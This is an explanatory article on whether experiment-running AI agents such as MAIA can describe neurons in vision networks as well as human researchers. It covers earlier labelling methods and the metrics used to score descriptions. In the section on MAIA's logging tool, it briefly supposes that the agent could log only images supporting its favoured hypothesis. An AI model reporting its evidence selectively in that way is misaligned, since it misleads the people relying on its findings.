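# Can AI agents that run experiments explain neurons as well as human researchers? MAIA and its successors

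## Neurons, descriptions and human neuron studies

Interpretability research studies how neural networks work internally. Much of it examines small parts of a network, often a single neuron. A researcher finds out which inputs make the neuron respond and describes them in words. This work is slow, and since 2017 several groups have tried to automate it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on neurons as well as describing them. In MAIA, a model that takes in both text and images chooses an experiment, runs it on a neuron of another network, reads the result and decides what to try next. The MIT team reported descriptions comparable to those of human experts. Judging that claim requires knowing how human experts study a neuron, what simpler methods could already do, and what "comparable"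 might mean.

### One neuron in an image classifier

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, passes it through a series of layers, and outputs a score for each category, such as "sea lion" or "table lamp". Each layer consists of neurons, which some papers call units. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, a single number that measures how strongly it responds to that input. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a given neuron should respond to.

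Researchers have studied one neuron in InceptionV1, an older classifier with about 10,000 neurons, in unusual detail. The neuron, called 3b:379 because it is number 379 in layer 3b, responds to curved lines at one particular tilt. *Curve Detectors*, a study by Nick Cammarata and others, reports a long series of tests on it. Across ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its activation is above zero in only 11 percent of cases, and strong activations are far rarer than weak ones.

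Networks like this one compute the same neuron at every position in the image, so a photograph yields a map of values. To reduce the map to one number per image, some methods take its average and others, including MAIA, take its maximum.

### How a person studies a neuron

Explaining a neuron usually starts with its exemplars, the dataset images that activate it most strongly. Many of the exemplars for neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so "clocks" and "the curved rim of the clock" are both sensible first hypotheses.

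To look beyond the strongest activations, Cammarata next drew images evenly from bins across the activation range. He hid the activations from himself and sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves at the right tilt, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images with no curve. The groups matched the activations well, and some of the mismatches were his own mistakes. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. When the team traced which earlier neurons had contributed to the activation, they found curves in many of the images he had not marked as curves.

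Photographs aren't labelled with the tilt or radius of their curves, so the team then drew its own curves and varied both. Some of these plain drawings, which contained no clocks, raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. But the neuron also responded to a wide range of radii and partly to straight edges, so perhaps any shape with the right tilt would activate it. To test this, the team drew angles, and then a series of shapes running from a sharp corner to a smooth arc. The strongest activation rose at each step as the corner became rounder, which supports the curve hypothesis. However, barely visible changes in tilt or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations.

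The general procedure is to look at exemplars, form a hypothesis, make or edit inputs for which rival hypotheses predict different activations, and revise. Published studies often go further. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that neurons like 3b:379 detect curves, and three of them rest on the network's weights. The researchers read the weights leading into the neuron, checked which later neurons use its output, and set weights by hand to build a curve detector that behaved much like the original. They still left open the possibility that some other, rare stimulus might activate the original neuron. MAIA's tools cover only inputs and activations, so an agent of this kind automates only part of what the most thorough human studies do.

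Studying neurons this thoroughly takes a long time. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons, mostly in networks that are tiny by current standards. In 2023, a team at OpenAI automatically described all 307,200 neurons in a version of the language model GPT-2. At ten minutes per neuron, a person would need about 51,000 hours, or some 25 working years, to do the same, and a neuron like 3b:379 would take much longer than ten minutes. Researchers now also describe SAE features, which are directions in a network's activations that a second network picks out. There can be millions of these, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out. The research group EleutherAI put the cost of describing 1.5 million of them in GPT-2 at $1,300 with one language model and $8,500 with another. However, in OpenAI's *Language models can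 explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of the automatic descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did.

### Three earlier automatic methods

Before MAIA, the main automatic methods for image networks were single-pass methods, which describe a neuron from a fixed set of images without running new experiments.

The oldest of the three picks from a list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset named Broden, in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The method runs every image through the network and keeps only the regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 percent. It then compares those regions, M, with the regions L that carry a given concept, using the ratio of their overlap to their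 combined area over the whole dataset:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The neuron's label is the concept with the highest ratio, provided that ratio is above 0.04. Suppose the neuron's active regions cover 1,000 pixels, the lamps in the dataset cover 1,500, and 200 pixels are in both. The ratio is 200 / 2,300, or about 0.09, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector. The threshold is low, and a neuron that responds to something missing from Broden cannot get a correct label.

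Bau and colleagues also made an early comparison with people. They took neurons for which raters had accepted a human-written label, and asked whether the method's label fitted the exemplars. In the last of the five layers tested, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, while a second group of raters accepted 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer, where neurons respond to simple colours and textures, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The paper calls the last-layer labels "comparable" to human descriptions despite the 20-point gap, so it is worth checking the figures wherever that word is used.

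MILAN, from some of the same MIT researchers who later built MAIA, did away with the list. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), the team showed people 15 exemplars for each of about 20,000 neurons, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each neuron, which gave 60,000 descriptions. On these the team trained a captioning model, which estimates how likely a person is to write description d for a set of exemplars E, and a language model, which estimates how likely people are to write d for any neuron whatever. MILAN chooses the d that maximises

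log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any neuron. This lets MILAN produce specific descriptions, such as "grass near animals" for a neuron that doesn't respond to grass without animals nearby. MILAN also makes mistakes that a person would not. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it left cupcakes out of its description of a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

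Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, needed neither marked pixels nor human descriptions. They relied on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers such that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. Their method has three steps:

1. For every image in a collection and every word in a vocabulary, compute how well the two match according to CLIP. The vocabulary is normally the 20,000 most common English words.
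2. Record the neuron's activation on every image.
3. Choose the word whose pattern of matches across the images is most similar to the neuron's pattern of activations.

The quality of the labels depends heavily on how step 3 measures similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron, so Oikarinen and Weng used a measure that gives most weight to images that activate it strongly. The method labels every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, in four minutes. In a check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, its labels matched well for 65.5 percent on average.

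### What exemplars leave out

All three methods rely on the images or regions where activation is highest, and a method that uses only these exemplars cannot tell which of two things that occur together activates the neuron. For example, if the exemplars of 3b:379 are full of clocks with round rims, "clock" and "curve" fit them equally well, and more photographs of round clocks will not help. Distinguishing the two requires an arc without a clock, or a square clock without an arc. People can make such inputs, and the main argument for letting an automatic system run experiments is that it could make them too.

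Exemplars also show only the top of the activation range. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the activation of each ResNet-50 neuron to zero, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images with the highest activation, the number MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26 percent of a neuron's total effect on average. That is almost nine times their share of the images, but still a very small part of the effect. The top tenth of the images accounted for 31 percent. One neuron, number 136 in a late layer, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its exemplars would not show the animals.

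The curve neuron does better on this kind of check, though not perfectly. *Curve Detectors* reports that curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total when activations were weighted by their size and frequency. It attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Running experiments does not solve the problem by itself, because MAIA's instructions ask which concepts *maximally* activate the neuron. An agent and a person who both followed those instructions could agree perfectly and still miss the dogs.

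One partial remedy is to use the least activating images as well. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of living neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, gave the model Gemini 3.0 Pro the 15 most and the 15 least activating of 1.2 million images, as ranked by a computer model of each neuron. Images generated from the resulting descriptions drove more than 96 percent of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Descriptions of what *suppresses* a neuron worked for 97.6 percent of neurons in V4, a later visual area, but for only 56 percent in V1, an early one. The researchers suspect that language may lack words for the simple patterns that V1 neurons respond to, which would also fit Network Dissection's poor results in first layers.

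Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a hidden common property and found none. Images optimised to activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny bonnets. A correct description of the neuron has to be a list, because "cats" is true but leaves out the cars. Researchers disagree about how common these neurons are, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) questions whether single neurons are the right unit to explain.

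### Four ways to match a human researcher

Olah and colleagues complained in 2020 that their field had no shared way of judging its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues leaned towards treating claims about a network as natural scientists would, as statements that an experiment can refute. The same disagreement applies to the claim that an agent matches human researchers, which can mean at least four things.

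Explaining neurons as well as a person can mean that the agent's descriptions predict activations as well as a person's do. MAIA's main score, the predictive test, measures this by checking whether images chosen to fit a description activate the neuron. The simulation score, common in work on language models, instead correlates real activations with those a model predicts from the description. Such scores work on any neuron and don't require a known correct description, but an imperfect description can still score well. "Clock faces" would probably do well for 3b:379, because clocks do activate it. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), repeats an objection from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that predicting activations is not enough and that a test should also intervene in the network, for instance by replacing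 the real activations with the predicted ones to see whether the network's output stays the same.

A stricter standard is agreement with a known correct answer. For each neuron in a classifier's last layer, that answer is the name of its category, and Oikarinen and Weng used these neurons to test CLIP-Dissect. Rott Shaham and colleagues built synthetic neurons that respond to a chosen concept. "Clock" would be a wrong description of a synthetic neuron built to respond to curves. But the image-recognition software behind these neurons cannot imitate low-level behaviour such as edge detection, so the test probably cannot include a neuron much like 3b:379.

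Another test is whether the agent reaches the same conclusions as published studies. Given neuron 3b:379 and no access to the literature, it would have to conclude that the neuron detects curves of a certain tilt, and its experiments would have to rule out clocks and angles. This test comes closest to measuring whether the agent can do a researcher's job. But few neurons have been studied this way, and a published conclusion, though well supported, could still be incomplete.

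Finally, an agent's description might be as useful to a person as a human researcher's. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested usefulness by giving people a description and four sets of images, and asking which set strongly activates the neuron. A more accurate description can be less useful for this task. "An arc with a radius of about 60 pixels, at this tilt" describes neuron 3b:379 more accurately than "clock faces", but someone sorting photographs quickly might do better with "clock faces".

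## How MAIA experiments on a neuron

In a MAIA run, a vision-language model writes a short Python program that tests something about the neuron. An interpreter runs the program and returns the resulting numbers and images to the model, which then writes the next program. Rott Shaham and colleagues built this agent without training a new model. They gave tools and two prompts to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. An earlier agent from the same group worked similarly but handled only text.

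### The query and the prompts

A run starts with a query, such as a request to describe unit 487 in layer 4 of CLIP. The backbone receives the query and a system prompt containing the tool specification, which documents two Python classes. The System class gives access to the neuron, and the Tools class contains functions for finding, making and describing images. For each function, the specification lists the inputs and outputs, advises when to use it, and includes a few sample programs.

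The sample programs also show how to design an experiment. One of them generates three scenes: a fox and a rabbit watching a film under a starry sky, a fox and a bear doing the same, and the fox and the rabbit again at sunrise. The second and third scenes each differ from the first in one respect, so a change in activation can be attributed to the rabbit or to the night sky. GPT-4V designed its own experiments after reading such samples. When the team tried two weaker models as backbones, LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both frequently copied the samples instead, even reusing the prompt "a dog standing on the grass". They also tended to describe the resulting images instead of revising a hypothesis. LLaVA-Next accepted only one image per turn, which makes comparing images difficult.

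A second prompt, the user prompt, sets out the task. For single neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues ask for the visual concepts that maximally activate the neuron, and warn the agent that these may be very specific, quite general, or a group of unrelated things. They then prescribe a cycle:

1. Summarise what the activating images have in common, ignoring earlier hypotheses.
2. Write a list of hypotheses, or update the existing one, with both general and specific candidates.
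3. Write one Python function that tests all the hypotheses and logs the results.
4. Wait for the output, then go back to the first step.

### Measuring the neuron's response

The System class loads a network, selects one neuron and makes that neuron callable. The agent passes a list of images to `system.neuron`, which runs them through the network. For each image, it returns the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image and a masked copy that darkens everything except the most strongly activating regions.

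The function accepts any image, photographed or generated, and the class works with different kinds of network without retraining. The team used it on ResNet-152, CLIP's image encoder, and DINO, a network with a different design that learned from unlabeled images.

The activation value and the masked image complement each other. Suppose a neuron has a high activation on a photograph of a man in a dinner jacket. If the visible region is at his throat, the jacket's lapels are probably irrelevant. But that region may contain a chin, a collar and a bow tie, and the mask doesn't show which of them the neuron is responding to.

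An activation value is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the last block of ResNet-152, the tested neurons had an average activation of 7.10 on images chosen to fit MAIA's descriptions and 1.74 on images chosen not to fit them. In the first block, the averages were 0.78 and 0.69. In the last DINO layer tested, they were −1.41 and −1.84. So an activation of 1 may be strong for one neuron and weak for another, and in some layers the agent has to detect very small differences.

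### Finding and generating images

The agent usually gets its baseline for later experiments from `dataset_exemplars`, and it often starts with this tool even though the prompt doesn't require it. The tool returns the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most, masked as above, along with their activations. These show how strongly real photographs can activate the neuron and roughly which part of each photograph is responsible. Once the agent has called the tool, the experiment log can add an instruction to keep experimenting whenever new images fall short of an activation threshold, so a plausible hypothesis that produces only weak activations should not end the run.

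To test images that aren't in the dataset, the agent writes text prompts and passes them to `text2image`, which calls the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. The agent can then separate things that usually appear together in photographs. Bow ties, for example, mostly appear on people in formal dress. For one neuron, the agent generated a bow tie on a pet and another on a child. High activations on both would show that the neuron can activate without an adult or a dinner jacket in the image.

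However, two generated images differ in many ways that the agent did not ask for, because the generator changes the lighting, background and pose each time. If "a man in a bow tie" activates the neuron more than "a man in a plain shirt", the cause may be the bow tie, but it may also be a more formal room or a tighter crop around the face. Generating many images of each kind would average out these accidental differences. The other solution is to change one thing in an image and keep the rest the same.

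### How an edited pair tests a cause

To use the `edit_images` tool, the agent supplies a prompt for a starting image and an editing instruction, such as "replace the dog with a lion". The tool generates the starting image, edits it with the model InstructPix2Pix, and returns both synthetic images. In the specification given to the agent, the function takes only text, so the agent cannot use it to edit the exemplars.

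Write a(x) for the neuron's activation on the starting image and a(x′) for its activation on the edited one. The quantity of interest is the difference:

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

If the edit changed only the bow tie, then the bow tie caused the difference in activation. Exemplars can show only that bow ties and high activations occur together.

The direction of the edit matters too. Adding a bow tie to a bare neck tests whether a bow tie is enough to raise the activation in that setting, while replacing an existing bow tie with something else tests whether the activation requires it. The two tests can give different answers. For example, if a neuron responds to both bow ties and microphones, adding a bow tie to a portrait will raise its activation, but removing the bow tie from a singer at a microphone may not change it.

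A single pair also tests an edit in only one setting. For example, adding grass beneath a cow should activate MILAN's "grass near animals" neuron, but adding grass to an empty car park should not. An agent that tried only the cow would conclude that the neuron responds to grass. To avoid this mistake, the agent can repeat the edit on different starting images in one program by supplying a longer list of prompts.

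`system.neuron` returns the highest activation in the image, so an edit can also fail to have its intended effect. If two people are wearing bow ties and the edit replaces only one tie, the maximum may not change. The masked image helps by showing which region produced the activation before and after the edit.

The argument depends on the editing model changing what the agent asked for and nothing else. Rott Shaham and colleagues found the model unreliable at removing objects, so the specification forbids instructions like "remove the bowtie" and recommends replacing the object instead, for example with a plain shirt. This makes the edits more dependable but the results slightly harder to interpret. If the activation falls, the bow tie mattered, but if it stays high, the bow tie may be irrelevant or the shirt collar that replaced it may also activate the neuron.

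Editing can also produce combinations that datasets are unlikely to contain. In one experiment, the agent added antelope horns to an image of a horse. If a neuron's exemplars show antelopes, this edit can test whether the horns activate the neuron without the rest of the antelope.

### A separate description, and the log

After each experiment, the agent has to interpret images it requested to test its own hypothesis, so it risks seeing what it expects. To reduce this risk, two tools pass the images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. `describe_images` returns a description of the visible regions in each image, and `summarize_images` returns what a group of images has in common. The specification limits `describe_images` to synthetic images, and its examples use `summarize_images` on exemplars.

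These tools let the agent check whether the activating region contains what the agent thinks it does. If the agent has been testing whether a neuron responds to neckties and the new instance describes the visible regions as "white fabric below a chin", the agent has reason to reconsider its hypothesis. The agent tended to use the new instance when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated. The check is only partly independent because both instances are the same model and presumably miss the same things.

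Finally, `log_experiment` stores activations, images, titles and notes. Anything the agent does not log is unavailable in later experiments. The prompt requires every program to end by calling this function, but the agent chooses what to include. It could in principle log only the images that support the hypothesis it favours.

### A run on the bow-tie neuron

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a run on one neuron. The agent first retrieved the exemplars, which showed people in formal attire and close-ups of their chins and necks. It then listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes of the neuron's activation. All of these are reasonable given the photographs, and a single-pass method would have had to choose among them at this point.

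The agent went on to test each hypothesis separately with generated and edited images. A program for this purpose, in the format that the prompt prescribes, could look like this:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    portraits = ["a man in an open-necked shirt"] * 3
    changes = ["replace the open collar with a bow tie",
               "make the man laugh",
               "replace the bare chin with a thick beard"]
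    pictures, captions = tools.edit_images(portraits, changes)
    scores, masked = system.neuron(pictures)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, captions)
    tools.log_experiment(scores, masked, captions, notes)
```

The program produces six images: three portraits, each followed by its edited version. The three starting portraits may show different men, so only the comparison within each pair is informative. What makes the experiment useful is that the hypotheses predict different results:

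| Edit | If expressions activate the neuron | If chins do | If neckwear does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a bow tie | No change | No change | Activation rises |
| Make the man laugh | Activation changes | No change | No change |
| Cover the chin with a beard | Little change | Activation falls | No change |

In the actual run, adding a bow tie to an image of a face increased the neuron's activation. Neither the expression hypothesis nor the chin hypothesis predicts that, since the face stayed the same. Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL that this approach identifies the specific cause of a neuron's activity, "much like a real scientific experiment".

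After this result, the neuron might still respond to bow ties in particular, to all neckwear, or to any dark shape below a face. Images of a long tie, a scarf and a black ribbon would help to distinguish these possibilities. The pictures of bow ties on a pet and on a child test whether the neuron responds only when an adult is wearing one. The human researchers used angles and arcs to narrow down their description of neuron 3b:379 in the same way, although they could vary the shape in small, measured steps.

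An agent restricted to text prompts would find those steps hard to reproduce, because an image generator can't precisely follow an instruction like "a slightly rounder corner". MAIA could perhaps draw the shapes itself, since it writes ordinary Python and `system.neuron` accepts any image. But the specification contains no drawing tool, and none of its sample programs draws shapes.

### Revising hypotheses and stopping

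After each experiment the agent updates its list of hypotheses, but the prompt includes the instruction to "only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments". This may have been meant to keep the agent from chasing images that barely activate the neuron. Taken literally, though, it would make the agent ignore some of its best evidence. If the activation collapses when a plain shirt replaces a bow tie, the agent has a strong reason to drop the chin hypothesis, even though no activation has gone up. The prompt also requires the agent to keep going until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, which it can hardly do without using low activations. GPT-4V had to reconcile the two instructions by itself.

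The stopping rule is also loose. The agent may finish once it is confident in a hypothesis "after proving it in multiple experiments". The prompt sets no minimum number of images and no size of difference that would count as proof. If a result is unclear, the agent may repeat the experiment, but it doesn't have to. Two runs on the same neuron could therefore stop at quite different points.

The agent then writes a description and a label. The description should be selective, so "dogs running on the grass" is better than "dog" if the neuron activates only when both the running and the grass are present. It should also be complete, so for a polysemantic neuron the agent joins the separate concepts with "OR". The label is a shorter version, such as "wheels on cars", and the agent writes a separate one for each distinct concept.

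Later systems kept this cycle but changed how it ends. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent named SAIA on the same plan, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the backbone. Its task is a little different: it looks for features of a scene that a model relies on to recognise an object. The main addition is a test of the agent's conclusion before the run can stop. In one run, SAIA had concluded that a model recognised teddy bears more readily in educational settings. The test then had four steps:

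1. A separate instance of Claude wrote prompts for teddy bears in educational settings, which should score high, and for teddy bears elsewhere, which should score low.
2. An image generator produced the pictures, and the model under study scored them.
3. The system compared the average scores of the two groups with a preset threshold for how far apart they should be.
4. Because the results did not fit, the agent received them and began a new round of experiments.

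The highest scores had come from pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent revised its hypothesis. Li and colleagues allow up to ten such rounds, but most runs stop after two to four. This stopping rule, unlike MAIA's, does not depend on how confident the agent is. It also makes the agent look at images that should score low, which MAIA's rule on updating hypotheses discourages.

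*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a simplified version of MAIA to label visual concepts, with vision-language models that run on local hardware. The agent receives the exemplars at the start and can generate images, edit them and test them on the neuron. It no longer has MAIA's separate description and summary tools. The prompt recommends small experiments of one to three images or edits, and after 25 rounds the system tells the agent to conclude. This limits the compute used in each run, but a difficult neuron may need more rounds than an easy one.

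### Limits of the design

MAIA can change only the images that go into the network, so its experiments cannot show whether later layers use a neuron's response to bow ties to recognise dinner jackets. A later agent for language models, described in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, can raise or lower an SAE feature inside Gemma-2-2B while the model generates text, and then read how the text changes.

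The agent also studies one neuron at a time, since each System object holds only one. A run would not reveal whether ten other neurons in the same layer also respond to bow ties, or whether the network represents bow ties by a pattern across hundreds of neurons. Running MAIA on many neurons does not solve this. In one application, MAIA examined 50 neurons of a network that classifies dog breeds, to find those that respond to a breed and not to its usual background. It chose 22, but it examined each neuron separately and had no experiment for testing how they work together.

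MAIA also focuses on high activations, and the log's threshold and the rule for updating hypotheses reinforce this focus. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to skiing and, more weakly, to dog-like animals. Even if the agent happened to generate an image of a dog for this neuron, the moderate activation would look like a failed hypothesis.

This focus comes largely from the prompts, so it is easier to change than the other limits. For the dog-breed network, Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote a different user prompt, under which even weak activation on a second breed counts against a neuron and the agent must reject the neuron if in doubt. For another task, they replaced the neuron with a classifier's score for one category and asked for settings in which that score is low although the object is present. MAIA found that the classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors. The tools were the same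 in both cases, so an agent with MAIA's tools can investigate weak responses when instructed to. The instructions for describing neurons don't include this, and the team used those instructions to generate all the MAIA descriptions it compared with human experts' descriptions.

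## How a neuron description is scored

A description such as "bow ties" implies that images with bow ties activate the neuron and other images don't. Scoring methods compare such predictions with the neuron's real activations. Most use a language model to make the predictions, and every method fails to detect some kinds of bad description.

### Too broad or too narrow

A description's precision is the share of inputs fitting it that activate the neuron, so precision falls when the description is too broad. Its recall is the share of activating inputs that fit it, so recall falls when the description is too narrow.

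*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron activates only on the pets, which are the dogs and the cat. The table shows the scores of three descriptions of this neuron. IoU is the overlap ratio from Network Dissection, and F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
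|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The description "animals" has perfect recall and "dogs" has perfect precision, so neither measure is enough by itself. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* criticizes researchers' use of a wide variety of metrics, often without justification, and proposes two sanity checks, a Missing Labels Test and an Extra Labels Test. A reliable metric must pass both, though a metric that passes may still be unreliable.

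Even F1, which reflects both faults, depends on the share of test inputs that are active. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, note that a judge who always answers "active" gets an F1 of 0.67 if half of the inputs are active, but only 0.26 if 15 percent are. An F1 of 0.6 could therefore be worse than always answering "active" on one test and quite good on another.

### The simulation score

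OpenAI introduced the simulation score in 2023. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Collect ten short texts. Five contain the neuron's strongest activations and five are random.
2. Give GPT-4 the description and the texts, and have it predict the activation on every token (a word or piece of a word).
3. Compute the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations â, over all tokens of all ten texts.

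The correlation is

r = Σ(a − mean a)(â − mean â) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² · Σ(â − mean â)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on the token "2000" and zero on nine other tokens. If GPT-4 predicts 10 for "2000" and zero elsewhere, the score is 1, because correlation ignores differences of scale. If one of the other tokens is "2001" and the description, "the years 2000 and 2001", leads GPT-4 to predict 10 there as well, the score drops to 0.67.

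The people whose descriptions beat GPT-4's were mainly contractors, judging by the OpenAI paper's credits, although the team also tried an early baseline with descriptions by researchers. The result therefore doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with professional neuron researchers. GPT-4's descriptions scored an average of 0.160 on 400 neurons that a later study sampled.

OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to its description, then revised it based on how the neuron activated on them. This is a small version of what MAIA does. Scores also rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions.

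### High scores for wrong descriptions

The "2000 and 2001" example comes from Jing Huang and colleagues, who used it in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* to show how a wrong description can get a perfect simulation score. Their imaginary neuron activates on "2000" only, so half of what the description covers is wrong. The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in the test, and the five top texts won't normally contain it. If a fraction q of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

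1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

For one text in a thousand, that happens about 0.5 percent of the time, so the wrong description scores as well as the right one the other 99.5 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues audited OpenAI's best descriptions to find out how often this matters. They sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons (0.6 percent of the total) that had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence, and the team checked whether the neuron activated. The team also searched a large body of text for things that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. In a manual check, more than 95 percent of the test sentences were valid, and the team removed the faulty ones.

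Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, so about a third of the predicted activations did not occur, and the descriptions covered only half of the actual activations. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in one test sentence, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions did contain information about their neurons, since F1 was 0.56 for the real pairs and zero when descriptions were paired with random neurons. But among these 300 neurons, the correlation between the simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so choosing the highest-scoring descriptions would not have produced more accurate ones.

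Part of the problem is that the descriptions are worded vaguely. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food, pizza ingredients, or both. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not cover question marks. A human researcher could be asked what they meant, but the scoring model receives only the text. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

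### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI developed tests that need less compute for SAE features, which are inactive on almost all text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* argues that a description of such a feature should mainly distinguish contexts where it is active from those where it is inactive, since predicting the exact size of each activation adds little.

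In detection, a language model reads the description and a passage, and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. Both tests use passages that activate the feature and passages that don't. One way to summarise the answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups:

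BA = ½ (share of active passages answered "yes" + share of inactive passages answered "no")

Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A detection test for this feature might have five active passages, three with "don't stop" and two with "won't stop", and five inactive passages, two that mention a bus stop and three that don't contain the word. The description "the word stop" is too broad. A model using it correctly marks all five active passages as active but also marks the two bus stop passages as active, so its balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + 0.6) = 0.8. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow. A model using it rejects all five inactive passages but misses the two "won't stop" passages, so its balanced accuracy is also ½ (0.6 + 1) = 0.8.

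If the inactive passages are a random sample of text, however, they will rarely contain the word "stop", so the broad description scores close to 1 while the narrow one stays at 0.8. The "2001" example has much the same problem. A test can expose an overly broad description only if it includes near misses, which random sampling seldom supplies. EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall, which means it also favours broad descriptions.

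Comparing a description's scores on the two tests can show what it is missing. A description that names the right tokens but not the right context can do well at fuzzing, where the candidate tokens are already marked, but worse at detection, especially when the tokens are common words. Detection is the easier test for a description that captures the kind of passage but not the particular token that activates the feature.

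### MAIA's predictive test

For image neurons, a test can go beyond existing data and generate new images to fit a description. Rott Shaham and colleagues used this approach to compare descriptions by MAIA, MILAN and human experts. For each neuron, the test has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives each description and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly, plus seven for unrelated, neutral images. For "intricate masks", the first group might include "a Venetian mask" and the second "a red bus".
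2. The prompts for all three descriptions go into one pool of 3 × 14 = 42.
3. A new instance of GPT-4 receives one description at a time and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. The image generator DALL-E 3 draws the chosen prompts, and the team records the neuron's mean activation on each group of seven images.

If a description is good, the neuron's mean activation should be high on the positive images and low on the neutral ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues report both means.

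The pool makes it harder for an incomplete description to succeed. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on trains and dogs and 1 on everything else, and the three descriptions are "trains", "dogs" and "trains or dogs". If GPT-4 tested "trains" only with prompts written for it, the positive images would all show trains and the neutral ones might show buses and flowers. The mean activations would be 8 and 1, the same as for the complete description.

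Suppose the 42 prompts in the pooled test include 11 trains, 10 dogs and 21 unrelated scenes. GPT-4 must choose the seven that fit the label "trains" least. If it rates a dog and a field of flowers as equally unlike a train, about two of its seven choices will be dogs. The neutral mean then rises to (2 × 8 + 5 × 1) / 7 = 3, so the gap between positive and neutral images shrinks from 7 to 5. The label "trains or dogs" keeps the full gap, because GPT-4 would not choose a train or a dog as a neutral image for it.

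The penalty appears only in the neutral mean. The positive mean of "trains" is still 8, so a comparison based mainly on positive activations would not show it. The penalty also requires at least one method's description to mention dogs. If MAIA, MILAN and the human expert all answer "trains", the pool probably contains no dogs and none of them is penalized. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the test "primarily discriminates between labeling procedures".

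Pooling can also help a description that is too broad, because the pool includes prompts written for more accurate descriptions. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 8 on trains and 1 on everything else. Two methods describe it as "trains" and one as "vehicles". GPT-4 wrote seven positive prompts for "vehicles", of which two show trains and five show cars or ships. If the test uses only those seven, the mean activation is 3. But the pool also contains 14 train prompts from the other two methods, which fit "vehicles" too. If GPT-4 picks seven of the 21 vehicle prompts at random, about five will show trains, and the mean will rise to about 6.3.

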